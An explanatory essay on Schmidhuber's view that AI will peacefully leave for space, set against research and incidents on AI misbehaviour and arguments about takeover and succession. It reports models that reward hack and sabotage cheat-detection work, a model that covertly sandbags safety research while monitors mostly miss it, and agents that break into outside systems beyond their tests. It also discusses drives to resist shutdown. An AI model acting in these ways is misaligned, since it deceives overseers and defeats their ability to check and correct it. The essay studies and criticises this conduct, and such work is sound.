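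This work is the best evidence for Schmidhuber's view. It led to ChatGPT, whose successors and competitors are helpful and polite in the great majority of ordinary conversations. Nobody had proved that they would be, but their developers rewarded good answers, and this behavior mostly carried over to questions no trainer had seen.

### Misconduct in trained models

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested what happens when training rewards the wrong thing. They gave a model documents about ways of cheating on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage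 the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its responses.

They then gave the model ordinary training with human feedback. It behaved well in conversations like those in its training, but it still misbehaved when it worked on its own as an agent. In a separate experiment, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated as much as before, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

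The experiment partly supports Schmidhuber. Training did give the model general habits, and the effect of a reward depended on how the model interpreted it, as it does with a child. But the habits were bad because the reward system didn't catch the cheating, and further training removed them only where the trainers had applied it. The researchers had taught the model about cheating and picked tasks that allowed it, so their percentages don't measure how often this happens in released models.

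Released models have also caused trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still judged the conduct misaligned, meaning out of line with what people intended, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The false briefing partly excuses the models. The cases are closer to Russell's Midas example than to a rebellion, and as individual incidents they don't show how often models behave this way.

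OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 700 agents took part, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Sepp Hochreiter, who invented LSTM with Schmidhuber, treated the breakout as a publicity stunt in an interview with Judex (2026), *KI-Forscher Hochreiter*, but METR's findings make that hard to believe.

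OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports the most troubling result for the education analogy. After staff noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

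The drop went together with Astra's ethical doubts. The model arguably should have openly refused some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. Instead it did worse work without saying so, and in that sense it didn't slavishly do as people told it. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, and the trainers couldn't correct behavior they hadn't noticed. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

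### When the pupil knows more than the teacher

These studies show that reward can produce good conduct in familiar settings but fail to do so in unfamiliar ones, especially when a model works alone for a long time. They don't show how a superhuman system would behave. In each case, people could recognise the misconduct once they looked closely enough, but they might not be able to recognise a superhuman system's misconduct even after looking closely.

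Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried to imitate that situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, label examples, and trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, which contained many mistakes. On language tasks, GPT-4 did more than copy the errors, and with an extra technique that reinforced its own confident answers, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5. But when the task was to predict which answers people would prefer, which is the basis of training by human feedback, simple training on the weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap between the two models.

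Developers could test Schmidhuber's view by running OpenAI's comparison of matched tasks on each new model and varying whether the model has reason to think that anyone is checking. The results would support him if models still behaved equally well across these comparisons as they became more capable, without a special fix for every new failure. They would support Russell if the gaps in behavior grew with more reinforcement learning, or if retraining closed them only on the tasks that the trainers had examined.

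A harder test would use trainers who can't judge the work. For example, people with no medical training could reward a model for its answers to medical questions. Doctors could then check whether the model had learned to give correct answers or only answers that sounded right to its trainers.

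## Expansion into space and the place left for people

Schmidhuber expected the machines to leave for space, where most of the resources are, once they set their own goals. He expanded on this argument a few months later in *Falling Walls*, an essay in Scientific American. He predicted that self-replicating robot factories would start in the asteroid belt and transform the solar system. They would fill the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years and the rest of the reachable universe within billions of years. The AIs themselves would travel as software, sent by radio.

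### Checking the numbers

The Sun shines in all directions, so Earth's share of the light is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance:

(6,371 km)² / (2 × 149.6 million km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is 0.45 billionths, so Schmidhuber's "less than one billionth" is right.

His date for expansion across the galaxy is harder to defend. AIs could travel by radio at the speed of light, but a slower craft would first have to build the receiver, which he admits in the essay "will take considerable time". A craft at a quarter of light speed would take 40 years to reach a star ten light years away, and each AI that followed by radio would take ten. The date therefore depends on how fast the craft can cross the galaxy, whose far edge is about 75,000 light years from Earth.

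| Speed | Time to reach the far edge |
|---|---|
| Voyager 1 (17 km a second) | 1.3 billion years |
| 1% of light speed | 7.5 million years |
| 10% of light speed | 750,000 years |
| 25% of light speed | 300,000 years |
| Light speed (radio, with receivers in place) | 75,000 years |

To finish in "a few hundred thousand years", the craft would therefore have to average roughly a quarter of light speed, including stops. If they advance ten light years at a time and each new factory takes 50 years to build the next one, the stops alone add 375,000 years.

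Energy is a smaller problem than it looks. Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* describes a paper by S. Ivliev in which a 10 kg probe needs about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules to reach 1% of light speed. A large power station produces that in half a day. To reach a quarter of light speed, the same probe needs about 650 times as much, or most of the station's output for a year, not counting losses or braking at the destination.

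A self-copying factory would weigh far more than 10 kg, though, and it would have to make its own computer chips, which today takes a supply chain of thousands of companies. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, and whether it can be done is a much bigger unknown than the speed.

Other people's estimates are mostly slower than Schmidhuber's. Michael Hart calculated in 1975 that explorers moving at a tenth of light speed would cross the galaxy in 650,000 years, or two million at most, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). Centauri Dreams (2013) gives a published range of 3 million to 300 million years for self-replicating probes. In a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), the physicist Frank Tipler explained that such a programme would be cheap because the builders would pay only for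 the first few probes, which would then make all the others.

Even the longest of these estimates is about 2% of the galaxy's age. Schmidhuber could be wrong about the date by a factor of a thousand without much effect on the rest of his argument.

He also said that the expansion would start this century. A first launch in that time is possible. The astronomer Michael Garrett, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), thinks lightweight electronic craft might head for the nearest star before the century ends. But the best-known design of that kind weighs a few grams and would fly past the star without stopping. In May 2026, Schmidhuber told an audience in Croatia that AI had "not yet conquered the physical" world, according to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026).

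### Why nobody has done it already

If filling a galaxy takes so little time, somebody else's machines should have arrived here long ago. This is the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked where everybody was. The puzzle gets worse on larger scales. Centauri Dreams reports a calculation that half the visible universe would be full by now if just one star in 100 quadrillion had sent out self-replicating probes at a tenth of light speed.

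Schmidhuber said on Lex Fridman's podcast that he has changed his mind several times about whether AI civilisations already exist elsewhere. As a boy he thought the huge voids between clusters of galaxies might be AI civilisations using all the starlight inside them, until he learned that gravity explains the voids. He next wondered the same about dark matter, but then it was hard to see why our own galaxy had any visible stars left. He now finds it plausible that we are the first, at least within a few hundred million light years. He added that this would make a nuclear war here a loss for the whole universe.

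In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, Aaronson discusses the economist Robin Hanson's answer, which allows for other civilisations. If machines set out from a galaxy 100 million light years away at 90% of light speed, we would see the first signs of them after 100 million years, and they would arrive only 11 million years later. Few observers would live in that gap, so most would see an empty sky. At a quarter of light speed, however, the gap would be 300 million years. Hanson's answer therefore helps Schmidhuber only if his machines travel much faster than his date for the galaxy requires.

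Garrett suggests that AI may be the explanation, because civilisations destroy themselves with it before they settle other planets. But then the AI would have to die out as well, because if it survived its makers, it could spread as Schmidhuber describes.

Astronomers can test some of this, because machines that use a star's light must give off waste heat. Roger Griffith and colleagues looked for it in about 100,000 galaxies in 2015 and found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. This counts against the idea that expansion is common, but it is consistent with both a universe where nobody has reached our level and one where AIs prefer not to expand.

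### Ants and frogs

Schmidhuber thinks that machines with a galaxy to explore would have little reason to harm people. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 interview, he drew on his view that beings mostly compete or cooperate with others like themselves. Frogs are interested in other frogs, and superintelligent AIs will be interested in other superintelligent AIs. People are smarter than ants but haven't killed them all, and he said the world's ants still weigh about as much as its humans. (Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues put it at about a fifth as much in 2022.)

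A better argument than the one about ants is that Earth is a poor site for machines that can live elsewhere. It has night, weather and corrosive air, and launching anything from it is expensive. People own almost nothing that such machines would need and couldn't follow them into space to compete. For a time, the machines would even have a reason to keep people safe. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), Schmidhuber said that curious AIs would want to understand life and their own origins. A much stronger species can also gain by protecting a weaker one. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of people protecting bees for their pollination.

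But curiosity protects people only while there is something left to learn. Under Schmidhuber's reward rule, a machine gets no more reward from a subject it fully understands than from a blank wall. He accepts this, and described "protection through lack of interest" to Fridman, saying that the AIs would lose interest in life once they understood it.

People's lack of interest in frogs hasn't protected them very well. Jennifer Luedtke and colleagues found in 2023 that about 41% of amphibian species were at risk of extinction. People drained their ponds, cleared their forests and spread their diseases without setting out to harm them. Schmidhuber conceded to The Hindu that people have exterminated many species by accident. He was answering the fear of a war between people and robots, and he may well be right about that, but he should worry about accidental harm.

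### Why more is nearly always better

Instrumental convergence, which gives Russell's coffee robot a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, is also the main theoretical reason to expect such accidents. Steve Omohundro made an early case for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and his list of drives also included keeping the goal unchanged. Nick Bostrom gave a similar list in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A machine that proves theorems and one that makes paperclips have different goals, but both can do more with more energy. The thesis doesn't cover every possible agent, since a machine whose goal was to make ten paperclips and then stop would have no use for the Sun's energy.

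Schmidhuber relies on the same thesis. He told Fridman it was "inconceivable" that an AI civilisation would not expand, because it would need matter and energy to compute. In Geneva he said that the sunlight that doesn't reach Earth was going to waste and that this was "not going to stay like that", according to the ITU captions. If machines built enough collectors around the Sun to catch all its light, including the light that now reaches Earth, Earth would freeze, even if the machines never touched its surface.

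Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superhuman AI could kill everyone, made this objection in 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Leaving a gap for Earth would mean the machines gave up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sunlight they could collect. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and however much Arnault has, he won't send you $77 unless he wants to.

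Yudkowsky also considers whether people could pay for their sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. But the weaker party may still not earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work often no longer paid for their hay. The United States had more than 20 million horses around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

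Distance makes the problem worse. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains most of the mass within four light years of Earth and is eight light minutes away. The next star is more than four light years away, so an expanding civilisation would probably use the Sun first. It could use the Sun and still spread into the galaxy, since some of the trillions of robot factories Schmidhuber spoke of at Lake Como could stay near the Sun.

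Schmidhuber expects fierce competition between many AIs with conflicting goals, so even if one left Earth its sunlight, a rival might take it. Competition could also help people if the AIs agreed to respect each other's property and included people in the agreement, but he gives no reason to expect that.

Yudkowsky is refuting only the argument that the size of the solar system makes people safe, which is a narrower point than his tone suggests. He agrees that an AI that cared about people could keep them alive on very little energy. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

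### How much an AI would have to care

Several of Yudkowsky's critics start from that small number. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training by human feedback, replied to *But why would the AI kill us?*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. He argued that a powerful civilisation could make itself safe from people using much less than a trillionth of its resources, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the energy to be gained. Readers made a related point in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. One wrote that people are asking to keep something they already have, rather than for a random gift. The request is more like asking Arnault for a $77 pension after he has taken over your company.

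How much an AI would have to care about people to spare Earth depends partly on how long doing so would delay its expansion into space. A rough estimate in the discussion of *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia* is that the delay might be only a month, since the AI could build from the Moon, Mercury and the asteroids instead. Even a month's delay would put some resources permanently out of reach, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away. By Toby Ord's figures in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of what anyone could ever reach, so a month loses about one part in 60 billion. On these numbers, an AI that gave people a billionth of its concern would accept the delay, but one that gave them a trillionth would not.

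In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt also estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of resources. But he notes that keeping people alive in a shelter would take fewer resources, and keeping them only as computer simulations fewer still, so an AI that cared very little might boil the oceans and still consider humanity saved.

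An AI that cares slightly about people might prefer a world with them in it, other things being equal, and still give them up for one more galaxy. *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"* raises this objection. Greenblatt answers that he means an AI that would accept small losses for people's sake when it has to choose. That makes his argument sound, but it leaves open whether training would produce such an AI.

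One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised a worse possibility. If an AI can pick up a trace of kindness from human writing, it can presumably also pick up a trace of cruelty or love of power, and acting on those would take just as few resources.

The critics have a good reply to Yudkowsky, but it doesn't save Schmidhuber's argument. Their reply replaces his indifferent machines with ones that care slightly about people, and someone would have to ensure that they do, which is the same problem the education analogy raised. Researchers can study a small version of this problem now by giving AI agents tasks in which sparing a bystander slightly reduces the reward. They could then measure how much reward the agents will give up, and whether that amount shrinks as models become more capable.

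### Forecasting succession and approving of it

In the extract that TelecomTV reposted, Schmidhuber says that people can "still feel beauty in being part of this grander process". In the essay, he writes more bluntly that humans won't play a significant role in spreading intelligence across the cosmos, and adds, "But that's OK." Some people may hope to join in by copying their minds into computers, but he thinks those copies would have to change beyond recognition to keep up with the AIs.

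Someone can accept either the forecast or the judgment without the other. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expects AI to make colonizing the galaxy possible, but he expects people to do it. Wilkins (2025) reports in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* that Hassabis thinks this could begin in 2030.

Schmidhuber's judgment has a history. Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children*, described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would inherit its culture and eventually leave their aged parents to fade away. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told an audience in 2023 that people should prepare for succession and not resist it. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, he gave an argument in four steps:

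1. No single body speaks for humanity and can decide what happens.
2. Researchers will work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents gain the most resources and power.

The first step is open to doubt, since governments have prevented some things, such as the cloning of human babies, without a world government. Even if all four steps are true, they show only that succession will happen. It could still be worth delaying, just as most people go to the doctor even though they know they will die.

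The comparison with children is a stronger argument for approval. Parents accept that their children will outlive them because they value their children's lives. Whether people should feel the same about AI depends on whether it has any experiences and on what it does. People would have little reason to be proud of unconscious machines that filled the galaxy with copies of themselves.

Critics have challenged both Schmidhuber's forecast and his approval of it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any attack, because governments and companies serve people partly out of a need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI would remove that need. Their account largely fits Schmidhuber's peaceful picture, but they treat the result as a catastrophe to prevent. In a separate essay that year, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*,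 Kulveit suggested that approval of succession spreads partly because it comforts people who build a technology they fear. That may explain why some people hold the view, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that life from Earth will fill the stars, but they object to risking everyone's death by rushing. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a review of their 2025 book by someone sympathetic to succession, quotes a footnote in which they express this hope. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* disagrees with both camps and thinks it would be wrong to dismantle the Sun at all, since most people would want to go on living on Earth in their own bodies.

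Schmidhuber's phrase "the universe wants to become intelligent" can't settle any of this. It is literally false, because the universe has no wants. It may be shorthand for a trend towards complexity, but the existence of a trend is not a reason to promote it. Evolution also produced smallpox, and people were right to eradicate it. Physicists expect the universe to run out of usable energy in the very long term, and nobody feels a duty to speed that up.

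He could drop the phrase and say simply that intelligence is valuable and that more of it is better, which many people would accept. That would still give no reason to accept the loss of humanity, because Earth gets so little of the Sun's light that the machines could fill the galaxy with intelligence and leave people their planet while giving up almost nothing.

Frank La Rue of UNESCO spoke later the same morning. He said that nobody would stop the development of AI and that UNESCO did not want to, because it could do much good. But he said technology must be "at the service of humankind and not substitute humankind", according to the ITU captions. He asked when machines would stop carrying out people's decisions and start deciding "instead of us". He wanted governments, companies and organised groups of workers, peasants and women to discuss who the technology was for.

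La Rue was thinking mainly of jobs, schools and privacy, and he didn't discuss expansion into space. Still, he and Schmidhuber disagree about whether humanity should give up its place to AIs, and evidence can't settle that question. Evidence might one day show whether AIs have experiences, or whether they would leave Earth alone, but people who agreed on those facts could still answer the question differently. *Die Herausforderung der KI liegt jenseits der Singularität*, an essay from the German AI research centre DFKI, treats the choice of goals as a matter for society and politics. On that view, AI researchers have no more right than anyone else to make the choice.
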